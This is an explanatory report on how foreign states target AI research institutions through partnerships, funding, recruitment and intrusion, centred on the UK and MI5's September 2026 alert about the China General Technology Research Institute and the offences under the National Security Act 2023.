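# Foreign state threats to AI research institutions and the checks used to detect them

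## What is research security, and why would a state target AI research?

Research security means protecting research from theft, unwanted transfer, misuse and interference by foreign states. It applies to every field of science, but artificial intelligence is now a central concern because hospitals, banks, armies and intelligence services can all use the same methods. Countries reported 250 policy initiatives on research security in 2025, almost ten times as many as in 2018, and the number of countries with such measures rose from 12 to 41, according to the OECD's *Why research security is back on policy agendas* (2025).

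Governments do not agree on the name or the limits of the field. In June 2022 the G7 countries agreed on a definition that covers undue influence, misappropriation and theft by states, militaries, their proxies or criminals. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 23 May 2024 on enhancing research security* (2024) also covers ethical violations, such as the use of European research to suppress fundamental rights. Under the EU definition, a university that helped a foreign police force build a surveillance tool would have a research security problem even if nobody stole anything. Dutch officials speak of "knowledge security" and Swedish officials of "responsible internationalisation". For *European research security*, James, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) interviewed more than 85 officials, funders, university managers and experts, mostly in seven European countries.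 Several said the differences in vocabulary matter little in practice because everyone recognises the same problems.

A state threat is covert or deceptive activity by a foreign government, or by others on its behalf, that harms the target country or institution. The British government's definition, in *A guide to the National Security Act 2023 for security professionals*, is broader and includes overt acts that go beyond ordinary diplomacy but fall short of armed conflict. Foreign interference is a type of state threat that consists of covert, corrupt or coercive attempts to influence decisions, research, teaching or speech. An embassy is interfering if it secretly threatens a lecturer's family, but publicly objecting to a lecture is influence, which the UK guidance *Protecting UK higher education from foreign interference* treats as a normal part of international relations. Many real cases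 fall between these two examples.

Research is dual use when it has both civilian and military or intelligence applications. This describes a larger share of research in AI than in most fields. For example, a model that finds tumours in scans may share nearly all its code with one that finds vehicles in satellite images.

Institutions use two main methods to spot threats early. Partner due diligence means checking who a proposed partner, funder or visitor is, who backs them and how they could use the work, both before and during a collaboration. Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of new threats, or of research fields about to become sensitive. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* describes it as a systematic examination of information for risks and opportunities beyond the current Parliament. It is much harder to judge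 whether horizon scanning has been done well because, unlike due diligence, it does not start from a name on a contract.

### The institutions concerned

This report covers institutions that do AI research outside technology companies. University groups are the most common. National institutes, such as the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's institute for data science and AI), work with many universities and government. Government AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test companies' most advanced models for dangerous abilities. National laboratories, such as Oak Ridge and Los Alamos in the United States, combine AI research with weapons or energy work and run supercomputers.

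These categories overlap. The members of the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the UK government launched in November 2024, include Oxford University, Queen's University Belfast, the Turing Institute and the innovation company Plexal (The Alan Turing Institute, *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*). In a partnership like this, the least careful member can expose what the others share with it.

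### Lawful exchange, unwanted transfer and crime

Most international research cooperation is lawful and welcome. In 2021, 60.4% of UK research outputs had a co-author abroad, according to *Trusted Research*, guidance from Britain's protective security and cyber security authorities (NPSA and NCSC). UK collaboration with China grew by 34.7% between 2018 and 2021, compared with 8.2% for the United States.

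Some transfers of knowledge are lawful but unwelcome to the country that loses it. The EU recommendation says that risky collaborations are "not always legally prohibited", and the British guidance warns of harm when a state-backed actor obtains research by legitimate means. Ken McCallum, Director General of the British security service MI5, gave an example from engineering in a joint address with the head of the FBI (MI5, 2022). A Chinese firm paid the British company Smith's Harlow £3 million in the first of three agreed technology transfers, received further valuable know-how and then abandoned the deal. Smith's Harlow went into administration in 2020. McCallum's point was that the buyer did not need clandestine methods. The academic equivalent might be a doctoral student who learns to build navigation models in Europe and then takes a post at a military university.

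What counts as a crime varies between countries. In the UK, the National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to obtain or disclose a trade secret without authorisation, or to pass on protected information, for or on behalf of a foreign power. A person also risks prosecution for accepting a benefit that originally comes from a foreign intelligence service, even through an intermediary, if they ought reasonably to have known its source. This last provision may matter most to academics, because whether accepting a grant is an offence can depend on who is behind the funder and what the warning signs were, even when the work is identical. Parliament has since added a power to designate bodies that act for foreign states, with sentences of up to 14 years for people who work for them, according to the government's *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026 overarching factsheet*. The bill became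 law on 8 July 2026.

### What is left to take when researchers publish their work

Academics publish most of their AI research, often with code and data, so it seems a foreign state could read the papers instead of spying.

Seeing an unpublished result early gives a competitor a lead of a few months, which matters little for much academic AI research, such as an ordinary improvement in accuracy. The lead matters more when the result has a security use. For example, someone who learns early how to fool a detection system can exploit the flaw until its owners repair it. Drafts and laboratory notes also record failed experiments, which papers usually leave out and which a competitor could then avoid repeating.

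Training data keep their value for longer. Research groups work with health records, faces, satellite images and other material that they may not publish. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers* summarises a 2025 report in which the Turing Institute's researchers warned that access to such datasets could give a hostile state insights relevant to defence planning and intelligence work. In these cases the state may be more interested in the information about people and places than in the AI.

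Another target is model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Few universities train models on the scale of the large companies, so their models are more specialised, such as a detector of faked video or a tool that flags malicious code. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* reports the Turing researchers' concern that an attacker could study a stolen defensive tool to learn how to evade it.

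Companies give government evaluators access to models that the public cannot inspect. Louise Marie Hurel, Elijah Glantz and Daniel Cuthbert examined that access for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* reports Hurel's view that the risks, from leaked intellectual property to exploitation by state-backed hackers, are poorly mapped. Even ordinary access to a model's answers has value, so an institution that guards its weights but is careless with its accounts is still exposed. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI said China-based companies were copying American systems through distillation, the training of a new model on an existing model's outputs.

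Published code generally reproduces the result in the paper. Developers more often keep private the software that cleans the data, recovers from faults and keeps a training run going across thousands of chips. The US case against Google engineer Ding Linwei, who was arrested in 2024, concerned about 2,000 pages on this kind of AI and supercomputing infrastructure, according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026).

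Documents leave out tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together. For example, an experienced researcher can guess why a training run is failing when a newcomer with the same code cannot. A state's surest way to acquire that skill is to hire the researcher or send someone to work alongside them. The Dutch intelligence service AIVD reported in 2026 that China attracts Western researchers to bring their knowledge back (Erasmus Magazine, *AIVD continues to warn about knowledge theft*, 2026).

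Computing power is the least discussed of these assets. A visitor with an account on a university or national laboratory cluster can use chips that the visitor's own country may be unable to buy. This risk is more theoretical than documented, since the evasions of chip controls that The Korea Daily describes involve companies and smuggled hardware. In a typical university group, people and sensitive data are probably the assets most valuable to a state. At a government evaluator, the access that companies have granted is more valuable than either.

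### Why academic AI is exposed

The case that academic AI is poorly guarded comes mainly from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Turing Institute. In April 2025, its researchers and colleagues at Cardiff University published *Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem*, which was billed as the first study of its kind to focus on AI.

CETaS first points to the norm of openness in research. Journals often reject papers that come without data and code, so an academic who withholds material for security reasons publishes less. Informal collaboration adds to the exposure because researchers share early ideas with peers long before anyone drafts a contract, which is when a university's checks usually begin.

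Academics' incentives also weaken research security. Government guidance is not binding, it comes from many departments, and following it takes hours that earn no academic credit. Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025) adds that academics must carry out slow checks on foreign partners without a clear view of current threats, and must guess how their work might be misused before anyone knows its uses. Because money is short, some academics have reason to accept funding from dubious sources, or to leave for better-paid posts at organisations that then exploit their expertise.

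Openness causes different losses from short funding and informal ties. Foreign laboratories can lawfully use whatever a journal requires authors to release, and no background check will stop them. Short funding and informal ties give covert actors a way in, because some researchers need money and some conversations happen without any university office knowing about them. A university could therefore tighten its partner checks considerably, and foreign laboratories would still learn as much from its publications as before.

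The evidence that institutions are vulnerable is also stronger than the evidence of actual losses. CETaS asked the government for case studies of threats it had intercepted or disrupted, which suggests that academics had few of them. The diagnosis of incentives is convincing, and it matches what James and colleagues heard elsewhere in Europe, where institutions named cost and a lack of skilled staff as barriers, but it does not show how often states exploit these weaknesses.

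### From geopolitical pressure to a target list

Targeting usually begins with a public national technology plan. McCallum cited the industrial plan Made in China 2025 as a public statement of intent, and quoted Xi Jinping as saying that China "must research asymmetrical steps to catch up and overtake" in core technologies where it could not otherwise catch up with the West by 2050. The current "AI Plus" initiative is broader. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, describes it as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and daily life, with scientific discovery among its six main areas. Most large countries have such plans. Officials, companies and universities can see from them which gaps the leadership wants closed and what it will reward, though the plans do not order anyone to spy.

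Other governments also restrict the lawful ways to acquire technology and expertise. The United States limits sales of Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China. In 2020 it stopped issuing visas in certain fields to researchers from universities of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. Britain tightened its vetting of foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects, and more than 50 students with links to the Chinese military left. The gap between China and the United States is widest in computing power, despite more than $100 billion of Chinese spending on advanced semiconductors in recent years. The United States accounts for 75% of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China for 15%, according to United Nations figures that The Korea Daily cites without giving their date. The gap in AI models is much smaller, with the best Chinese systems trailing the best American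 ones by months.

In the last step, a country instructs its intelligence service or that service's helpers to obtain what it can neither buy nor yet build. Outsiders seldom see these instructions, called collection tasks, so the evidence for this step is indirect. Made in China 2025 included aerospace among its sectors, and in 2021 a US court convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), of economic espionage against the aviation industry. The nearest equivalent in AI is a September 2026 MI5 alert about a Chinese institute that funded British research, reported in AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026).

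Even when stolen technologies match a state's plans, the state may not have directed the thefts. Valuable technologies attract all kinds of thieves, and an engineer who expects a reward for bringing home a scarce skill may act without instructions. Directed and independent theft can also happen at the same time. A plan creates demand, some people respond to it for profit, and intelligence services go after what the market does not supply.

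An effective export control makes the thing it blocks more valuable, which increases the reward for getting it covertly. If chips are scarce, know-how that gets more from each chip is also worth more, and universities produce that know-how. Governments therefore tend to need export controls and research security together.

### Knowledge that flows both ways

China now supplies research and technology to the West as well as taking it. Chinese companies publish the strongest AI models whose weights anyone can download, and American researchers and firms build on them. The OECD notes that Chinese scientists continue to contribute substantially to global research. Brendan Walker-Munro, an Australian research security scholar, warns in a commentary from Southern Cross University that some restricted partners are far more scientifically advanced than Australia, so cutting ties with them could cost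 Australia access to new technology.

China's progress in AI weakens the argument for treating all Chinese interest in AI research as predatory. A country that leads in a subfield has little to gain from stealing research in it, and a Western group that refuses to collaborate there may lose more than it protects. China still has reason to target what it lacks: experience of training on the largest clusters, chip design, unreleased American models, and data about other countries' people and defences. Its progress also makes stolen knowledge more useful, because a laboratory with able engineers can use a leaked technique within weeks, while a weak one may never manage it.

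### Russia, Iran and North Korea

CETaS named China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the greatest state threats to academic AI research. James and colleagues found that officials in the seven countries they studied usually named China, Russia and Iran. The four states have different aims. The AIVD says China aims to reshape the world order to suit its interests, with advanced technology as a means. It also says China's efforts to acquire expertise are illegal. The Jerusalem Post reports that China denies acting illegally.

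Russia's needs are more immediate. The AIVD believes Russia is preparing for a long confrontation with the West, and sanctions since the invasion of Ukraine have cut it off from many Western suppliers and laboratories. This suggests it wants research it can use in weapons, cyber operations or propaganda, rather than research that would help it compete to build the best general model. Russia denies planning to attack NATO countries and accuses the West of threatening its security.

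Erasmus Magazine's *Secret services warn of knowledge leaks* describes a Dutch intelligence threat assessment that grouped Iran with Russia and China as states that need Western knowledge for their economic and military development. Iran has been under sanctions for much longer than Russia, and even routine equipment and training can be hard for it to obtain lawfully. It may therefore be interested in work that a British or American group would consider unremarkable.

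Public evidence is thinnest for North Korea. UN sanctions have suspended most scientific cooperation with it since 2016, so its researchers rarely appear as open partners. North Korea is more likely to gain access through intrusion, or through people working under false identities, than through a joint project.

Knowledge that one of these states obtains could in theory reach the others. DIGIT's *How Worried Should We Be About Hostile State AI Collaboration?* reports that a later CETaS study of such sharing found early indications of cooperation on AI between pairs of them, but no direct evidence of a joint effort by all four. Institutions checking a Russian partner therefore have some reason to consider Chinese links, but no one has shown that the four states pool stolen research as a single bloc.

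### China's warnings about foreign spying

China also says it is a target. In June 2026 the MSS warned that foreign intelligence agencies recruit people in China online with part-time photography jobs and paid research assignments, then send them to military and technology exhibitions to gather details (Global Times, *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks*, 2026). The warning was not specific to AI. Western services warn their own academics about much the same method, in the form of flattering offers of consultancy work.

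*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the head of the ministry, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking ability that put China's infrastructure at risk. According to the article, Chen did not allege that anyone had used them against the country.

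China's treatment of its own specialists shows more about what it wants to protect than its public notices do. On 15 September 2026 it introduced exit bans for citizens it considers a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, as Beijing and Washington accused each other of stealing AI capabilities (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that officials had told some leading AI and chip specialists that their families also needed approval to travel abroad. A Korean account of the Bloomberg story, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), adds that China had restricted travel by university researchers before it extended the controls to private companies. The government evidently fears losing knowledge through these specialists and their families and regards people as the asset that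 matters, and it controls them to a degree that no Western university could.

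## How does AI research reach a foreign state through partnerships and funding?

Researchers at Western universities exchange money, students, code and ideas with foreign partners every day, with or without a signed agreement, and their universities have no equivalent of China's exit bans. A foreign state can obtain research by joining these exchanges or paying for them. The routes differ in what they transfer, how much the university can see, and at what point someone breaks the law.

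### Sponsored projects and joint laboratories

In a sponsored project, an outside body pays a university for a defined piece of research. The sponsor usually receives progress reports and results before publication, and often the code and a first option to license it. Because money changes hands, the university's research office reads and signs a contract, so more people know about a sponsored project than about most other foreign links. They know who signed the contract, but the signatory may be passing on someone else's money.

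Most such projects are lawful in Britain. The usual legal limit is export control, which covers knowledge as well as goods, so a researcher needs a licence to email controlled software or designs abroad. Published work and basic scientific research are exempt, so a project's published paper can be sent to China freely even if its unpublished code needs a licence. Most AI software is not on a control list, but it can still need a licence if the government tells the university that it may be for military use in a country under an arms embargo. China counts as an embargoed country for this purpose.

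A joint laboratory lasts longer than a single project and transfers more tacit knowledge, because the two sides share staff, students and equipment for years. The foreign partner also helps choose which problems the laboratory works on. Universities announce these laboratories publicly, but outsiders seldom see the work programme or learn how the partner plans to use the results.

In 2022, Imperial College London decided to close two research centres funded by Chinese state aerospace companies after the government refused export licences. Those centres worked mainly on materials. Another agreement, which Imperial ended in 2021, was closer to AI. It planned a centre whose subjects included computer vision, in partnership with the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute, a Chinese defence research body that also develops unmanned warships. The agreement and the institute's naval work are documented.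 It is reasonable to infer from that work that the computer vision research would have been used in warships, but nobody has shown this.

### Co-authorship

Researchers usually need no contract to write a paper together. Two of them might meet at a conference, share a draft by email, and be working in the same code repository a few months later. A partner sees much that the published paper will leave out, and the university may not know about the exchange until the paper appears and the exchange is over. Co-authorship is therefore among the hardest routes for a university to check beforehand, although it is the easiest for an outsider to study afterwards.

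Zhejiang Lab is the best-known AI example. Zhejiang's provincial government, Zhejiang University and the technology company Alibaba founded it in Hangzhou in 2017. In 2025, reporting drew attention to papers that Western researchers had written with the lab and with other Chinese AI institutes with ties to state surveillance. A joint paper proves that two groups worked together and shows what they worked on, but it is much weaker evidence that the police used the result. Showing that would require a purchase record, a product or a patent that links the paper to a police system.

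A surveillance company can use a published method, such as a better way to follow a person from one camera to the next, whether or not a Chinese institute helped write the paper. But a Western co-author also trains the partner's students and helps them adapt the method to their own data. How much this help matters probably varies a lot from paper to paper, and counting joint papers can't measure it.

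Co-authorship of this kind generally breaks no law. Under the EU's broader definition it can still be a research security problem.

### Second jobs, talent programmes and visitors

An academic with a dual appointment holds posts in two countries. The second employer gets some of the academic's working time and tacit knowledge, and sometimes a laboratory with the same equipment and research plan as the first. Colleagues abroad know all about the arrangement, but the home university may know only what the academic chooses to declare.

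Talent programmes are state schemes that recruit scientists from abroad by offering a salary, research money and often housing. China's Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, is the most famous. Many countries run such schemes, and most people who join them are moving to a better job. Western governments worry more about the part-time version, in which the recruit keeps their original post and does not disclose the new one.

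The clearest criminal case involves Charles Lieber, a chemist who chaired his department at Harvard. He had a Thousand Talents contract with Wuhan University of Technology that provided for up to $50,000 a month and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of tax offences and of lying to federal authorities about the contract. The contract itself was legal, and prosecutors never accused him of passing on secrets. A month later prosecutors dropped a similar case against the MIT engineer Gang Chen because they had concluded that they could not prove it. The two cases suggest that such prosecutions depend heavily on exactly what the funder's forms required the researcher to disclose.

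Visiting students and fellows come from abroad to join a research group for months or years, often on a scholarship from their own government. They may get access to the computing cluster, shared code and group meetings. Few people in the laboratory know what a visitor has promised the sponsor, which may include regular reports or a period of work at home afterwards. In Britain, visitors from many countries need government clearance before they start research in sensitive subjects. A visitor who copies files without permission may commit an offence, but describing what they learned to a former supervisor is usually not a crime.

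Universities tend to examine research agreements but overlook who has access to the research. Graeme Stewart, head of public sector at the security company Check Point, told Muncaster (2026), in *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans*, that checks must go beyond the names on agreements and cover who can reach the datasets, source code and AI models. Check Point sells security products, but the advice applies well to visitors, who may never sign a research agreement.

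### The MI5 alert of September 2026

The most serious public allegation about research funding in Britain concerns the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), sometimes translated as the China Academy of General Technology. On 30 September 2026, MI5 advised universities to immediately review any current or planned work with it. AsiaOne reports that this was the first alert MI5 had published independently. Until then, the security services had usually spoken privately to senior managers, according to Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026). Wonkhe, which covers higher education policy, interpreted the change as a sign that these private conversations had not worked well enough.

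MI5 claimed that CGTRI has "very strong ties" to the MSS, and that its primary purpose is to pay for academic research that "directly improves MSS technical capability for espionage". It also claimed that more than 100 UK-linked academics had contributed to projects that the MSS funded through CGTRI. The subjects included AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding a message inside an ordinary file or object). Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026) describes CGTRI as part of a state-owned conglomerate.

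Steganography is a good example of research in which an academic might see nothing wrong. A computer can hide text in a photograph by changing the colours of some pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Neural networks can learn where such changes are hardest to detect, and other networks can learn to find them. Many researchers work on this for peaceful reasons, such as marking pictures so that their owners can prove where they came from. An intelligence service can use the same methods to send an agent instructions in an ordinary-looking holiday photo, or to get commands past a company's defences to malware planted on its network.

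The government went further than MI5, which had advised a review. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said academics should "end all arrangements" with the institute, according to Associated Press' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026). Jarvis also wrote to every university vice-chancellor in the country.

China's embassy in London rejected all the allegations as "imaginary and purely fabricated" and said it had complained formally to Britain. It urged British intelligence authorities to stop undermining educational exchange and research cooperation with China. In the statement AsiaOne quotes, the embassy did not say what CGTRI is, who funds it or what it does with the research.

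The first public example came nine days after the alert, when Simpson (2026), in *Sheffield professor collaborated on work funded by a front for Chinese intelligence*, reported that the Sheffield Tribune had found three CGTRI-funded papers involving a Sheffield professor. Reporters found the papers so quickly that it suggests universities' own checks might have found them too. The papers do not show that the professor knew of any link to the MSS.

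### How the money could reach a researcher unseen

MI5 said that some academics may not have known that CGTRI was funding the Chinese project they contributed to. MI5 has not published the path of any payment, but ordinary academic practice is enough to explain how a researcher could remain unaware of the funding.

Suppose an intelligence service wants a better way to hide data in video. It funds a research institute with an ordinary name, which offers a grant for work on "robust information embedding". A professor at a well-known Chinese university wins the grant. Because the grant's title sounds academic and the institute looks like any other state research body, the professor may not know that the money comes from an intelligence service.

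The professor then writes to a colleague in Britain whose work on compressing video is relevant, and proposes a joint paper. The colleague knows the professor and the university, and both are respectable. If the British side needs money, perhaps for a research assistant, the Chinese university can pay it under a contract in its own name. The British research office checks the Chinese university, finds a civilian institution with no obvious military links, and approves the project. CGTRI appears nowhere in the paperwork. The British researcher might first see its name in the list of grants at the end of the draft, next to several other Chinese funders, and not find it unusual.

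The results return by the same route. The Chinese professor owes the institute a report, which the British colleague never sees. It may include the code, the failed attempts and the advice the colleague gave by email. The published paper is still genuine and may be good.

In many such cases no money would cross the border. The Chinese grant would pay for the Chinese half of the work, and the British academic would contribute time that a British university had already paid for. MI5's wording, that academics "contributed to projects", covers this as well as direct payment. Press accounts were less careful. In *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's story, China Money Network reported that CGTRI gave money to 100 or more academics, some of whom also received Chinese awards. Times Higher Education wrote that the academics had all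 contributed unknowingly, while MI5 said only that some may have been unaware. MI5's wording is the safest guide, and it leaves open how many of the academics were paid and how many knew.

### Sections 3 and 17 of the National Security Act

MI5 pointed academics to two sections of the National Security Act 2023. Which offence could apply depends on whether the researcher was paid and what they knew.

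Section 3 of the *National Security Act 2023* makes it a crime to assist a foreign intelligence service. A person commits the offence if they intend their conduct to materially assist such a service. Under section 3(2), they can also commit it without that intention, if their conduct is likely to materially assist the service in "UK-related activities" and they know this or "ought reasonably to know" it. UK-related activities are those that take place in the UK, and those abroad that harm its safety or interests. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison (Jones, 2026, *MI5 tells universities to review ties to China-linked research funder*).

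Prosecutors do not have to identify which foreign service benefited. The offence also applies to British people overseas, so it could cover a British professor on sabbatical in Hangzhou. The Act defines a foreign intelligence service broadly, as any person whose functions include carrying out intelligence activities for a foreign power, and in law a "person" can be a company or an institute. It is less clear whether paying for research counts as an intelligence activity. Prosecutors could avoid that question by arguing that the service was the MSS and that CGTRI acted for it.

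Section 17 makes it an offence to obtain, accept or keep a benefit that comes from a foreign intelligence service, even through an intermediary. Section 17(1), like section 3(2), tests what the person knows or ought reasonably to know. The benefit can be money or anything worth money, such as flights or a hotel room. The offence generally excludes reasonable payment for goods or services, as long as supplying them is not itself an offence. The Home Office factsheet *Obtaining a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service* describes the target as benefits with "no legitimate basis".

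Under that exclusion, a fair fee for honest consultancy would normally fall outside section 17. If the consultancy amounts to assisting a foreign intelligence service under section 3, the exclusion no longer covers the fee, and the academic could face charges under both sections. An academic who contributed to a CGTRI project without receiving anything could face only the section 3 charge.

### What changed when MI5 published

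Before 30 September 2026, an academic who knew that CGTRI was paying for a project could say that nothing public tied CGTRI to Chinese intelligence. MI5 accepted that many institutions and individuals had acted in good faith, because CGTRI had hidden its links. Wonkhe's reading is that anyone whose research CGTRI supports can now be said to have reason to know about its links to the Ministry of State Security (MSS). The change applies only to conduct from that date, since both offences depend on what a person knew, or should have known, at the time.

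The wording of the Act is slightly more favourable to academics than that reading suggests. In both sections the test is what a person ought reasonably to know "having regard to other matters known to them". A court would start from the facts the academic knew, then consider what a reasonable person would have concluded from them. An academic who had not heard of the alert could still try to argue ignorance. The minister's letter makes that argument harder, because a university that passes it on to its staff informs them of the alert.

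The position is less clear for an academic who has read the alert but sees only a Chinese university's name on the contract. MI5 advised academics to find out where the funding ultimately comes from in any research collaboration with a Chinese institution. A prosecutor might argue that an academic who ignored this advice ought to have known what a simple question would have revealed. The defence would reply that the test concerns what the academic knew, and that official advice does not create a duty to investigate. An academic who had asked the Chinese partner in writing who was funding the work would be in a much better position.

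Section 17 covers keeping a benefit as well as accepting one. An academic who innocently accepted money in 2024 and still has it may now know enough to commit the offence by keeping it. The same could apply to laboratory equipment bought with the grant. This may be one reason MI5 urged anyone continuing with CGTRI-funded research to take independent legal advice.

Even then, a prosecution would not be simple, because under section 3(2) prosecutors must show that the work was likely to give the MSS material help in activities related to the UK. Unpublished code that an academic has tuned to the funder's needs is a much stronger basis for a charge than a paper on hiding data in video, which helps everybody who reads it a little.

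Critics think section 3(2) reaches too far. The legal commentary *The curious section 3 of the new National Security Act* warns that it may make prosecution easier but leave the law less clear and free expression less protected. Police used the section on 4 March 2026 when, in an investigation relating to China, they arrested three men on suspicion of assisting a foreign intelligence service. The published description of those arrests does not mention universities.

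The power to designate state-linked bodies, which Parliament added in July 2026, could remove some of the uncertainty. UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) says that some of the new offences treat designated bodies much like foreign intelligence services, so people who materially assist them can be prosecuted. The bill also proposed a section 17C on accepting benefits from such a body, which IRSTL's *Note on Receipt of Information* (2026) describes as modelled on section 17. The Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation wrote that note mainly out of concern for humanitarian workers, who sometimes have to deal with unpleasant organisations. Designation would help academics because they could look up a name on an official list. Prosecutors would presumably no longer have to prove the body's secret link to an intelligence service.

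### The evidence behind the alert

MI5 published its conclusions but very little of the evidence behind them. It gave the institute's name, its alleged purpose, a rough number of academics and four subjects. It did not name the academics, universities or projects, or give dates or sums of money. It also did not explain how it connected CGTRI to the MSS, or describe a case in which Chinese spies had used the research. According to China Money Network's summary, MI5 believes it has clear evidence that sensitive information went back to Chinese intelligence, but that evidence is not public.

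Some press coverage also used stronger language than the alert. Headlines called CGTRI a "front", which suggests that the MSS created or runs it, and the Guardian's story went further by describing research as stolen. The passages journalists quoted from the alert refer to "very strong ties" and a primary purpose. An institute could fit that description and still be a real research funder whose staff think of themselves as civil servants or scientists. The difference matters little in practice to a British university, because the results reach the same place either way.

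The public evidence is uneven. The Sheffield Tribune's papers support the claim that CGTRI funds research involving academics in Britain, and they don't depend on secret intelligence. For the link to the MSS, the public evidence is MI5's statement. That statement deserves some weight, because intelligence services rarely publish their sources and MI5 would be embarrassed if its first independent public alert were wrong. But MI5 is one party to a dispute, and the other party denies the link. The claim that the research improved China's spying has the least public support.

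The security company Recorded Future has made a fuller public case about another Chinese institute, BIETA, a Beijing body that researches steganography. Using only open sources, Recorded Future's *BIETA* concludes that the institute is "almost certainly" affiliated with the MSS, "very likely" led by it, and "likely" a public face for one of the ministry's own research institutes. Those grades show how sure the analysts were of each step, which MI5's alert does not do. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence and so has an interest in finding threats. Its work does not confirm anything about CGTRI, a separate organisation, but it makes MI5's account more plausible because it points to another apparently civilian institute that works for the MSS on the same unusual subject.

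## How are individual researchers approached and their systems broken into?

A foreign state can reach a researcher without any partnership, which leaves the research office no contract to check. Its officers can contact the researcher under a false identity, or hackers working for it can break into an email account or a research group's shared computers.

### False recruiters and paid consultancy

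Researchers get many genuine messages from recruiters, so a false one doesn't stand out. Ken McCallum of MI5 said in 2023 that suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in the UK online, according to City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk*. That number presumably includes many who never replied. The Independent's *Universities and politicians briefed on China and Russia spy threat* reports that McCallum and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre have since told vice-chancellors from more than 70 universities that Chinese agents use LinkedIn and offers of money to recruit academics and students.

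In June 2026 the FBI, MI5 and the Australian, Canadian and New Zealand security services issued *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a joint bulletin warning about recruitment by China's military intelligence services. *Got a LinkedIn message from a recruiter?* (Cluley, 2026) summarises the warning. Officers pose as staff of a consultancy, think tank or recruitment firm and advertise for analysts. They rank applicants by their likely access to sensitive information, then interview them online and ask about their government contacts. The first assignment is a trial report on a broad subject such as trade or China's relations with another country. For later reports, the recruiter says the client needs more privileged information, and usually moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. The recruit earns between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per report, often paid from the account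 of someone they have never met.

The bulletin is mainly about people with security clearances, but it names academics among those with indirect access to government information. The same steps would work on an AI researcher. For a postdoctoral researcher who knows how to train models across many chips, the first assignment might be a $500 summary of published papers, the second a report on promising methods not yet in print, and the third an explanation of why a particular group's training runs failed. Anyone could write the first report with a clear conscience, but by the third, the researcher is passing on colleagues' unpublished work, has hidden the income from the university, and may be afraid of being exposed if they stop.

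China's embassy in London called the bulletin "entirely fabricated" and "malicious slander", according to SecurityBuzz's *Five Eyes Warns Chinese Intelligence Is Using Job Platforms to Recruit Sources*.

The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center gave universities similar advice in August 2025. Its bulletin, *Safeguarding Academia*, describes elicitation, or drawing specific information out of someone through seemingly casual conversation. Signs include a professional contact who asks for things outside the agreed work and an acquaintance who knows more about the research than they should. The bulletin also warns that real or fictitious companies hire academics as short-term consultants to get at their expertise. In one case, a South Korean consulting firm that was a front for the People's Liberation Army offered American semiconductor experts more than $300 an hour to work for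 unnamed clients.

Expert networks make the client even harder to identify. These companies connect specialists with paying clients, many of which are ordinary businesses. In the 2023 fiscal year, some networks contacted cleared employees of American defence contractors about subjects such as missiles and cybersecurity. They occasionally sent written questions whose answers would have included export-controlled information. The networks had offices in China and Russia but also in the United States, Britain and Germany, so the caller's location doesn't reliably show who is paying. A researcher who gets such a call can ask for the client's name, and refuse the work if the network won't give it.

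### Impersonated students and unexpected invitations

*Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford*, published in 2025 by the student newspaper The Stanford Review, describes how someone using the name Charles Chen posed as a Stanford student on social media for years. He wrote to several students, nearly all of them women who researched China. He first asked one of them, whom the newspaper calls Anna, about networking. He then asked whether she spoke Mandarin, sent her videos of Americans who had become famous in China, and offered to pay for a trip to Beijing. He told her to stay no more than 144 hours, to avoid attention over her visa, and to write to him only on the Chinese version of WeChat. He also mentioned details of her life that she had never told him.

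Anna went to the authorities, who found that Chen had no connection with the university. The experts who helped her thought he probably worked for the Ministry of State Security. Chen's known targets studied China rather than AI. The newspaper also claims that people who are not professional spies collect information for China throughout Stanford, particularly in AI and robotics, but its sources for this are anonymous faculty members. The article is much better evidence of how one approach developed than of how much spying goes on at Stanford.

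Other impostors ask to join the research group. *Safeguarding Academia* describes a Chinese student who told an aerospace professor in Michigan that she came from a civilian institution, when she belonged to a college for military officers. The professor said she pressed him for sensitive details and seemed to want them for military satellites. Russia has enrolled intelligence officers under false nationalities. One posed as a Brazilian graduate student at Johns Hopkins University from 2018 to 2020, among classmates who were likely to take government jobs. Such a false identity takes years to build, so an intelligence service would probably save it for reaching future officials and use a quicker method to get research.

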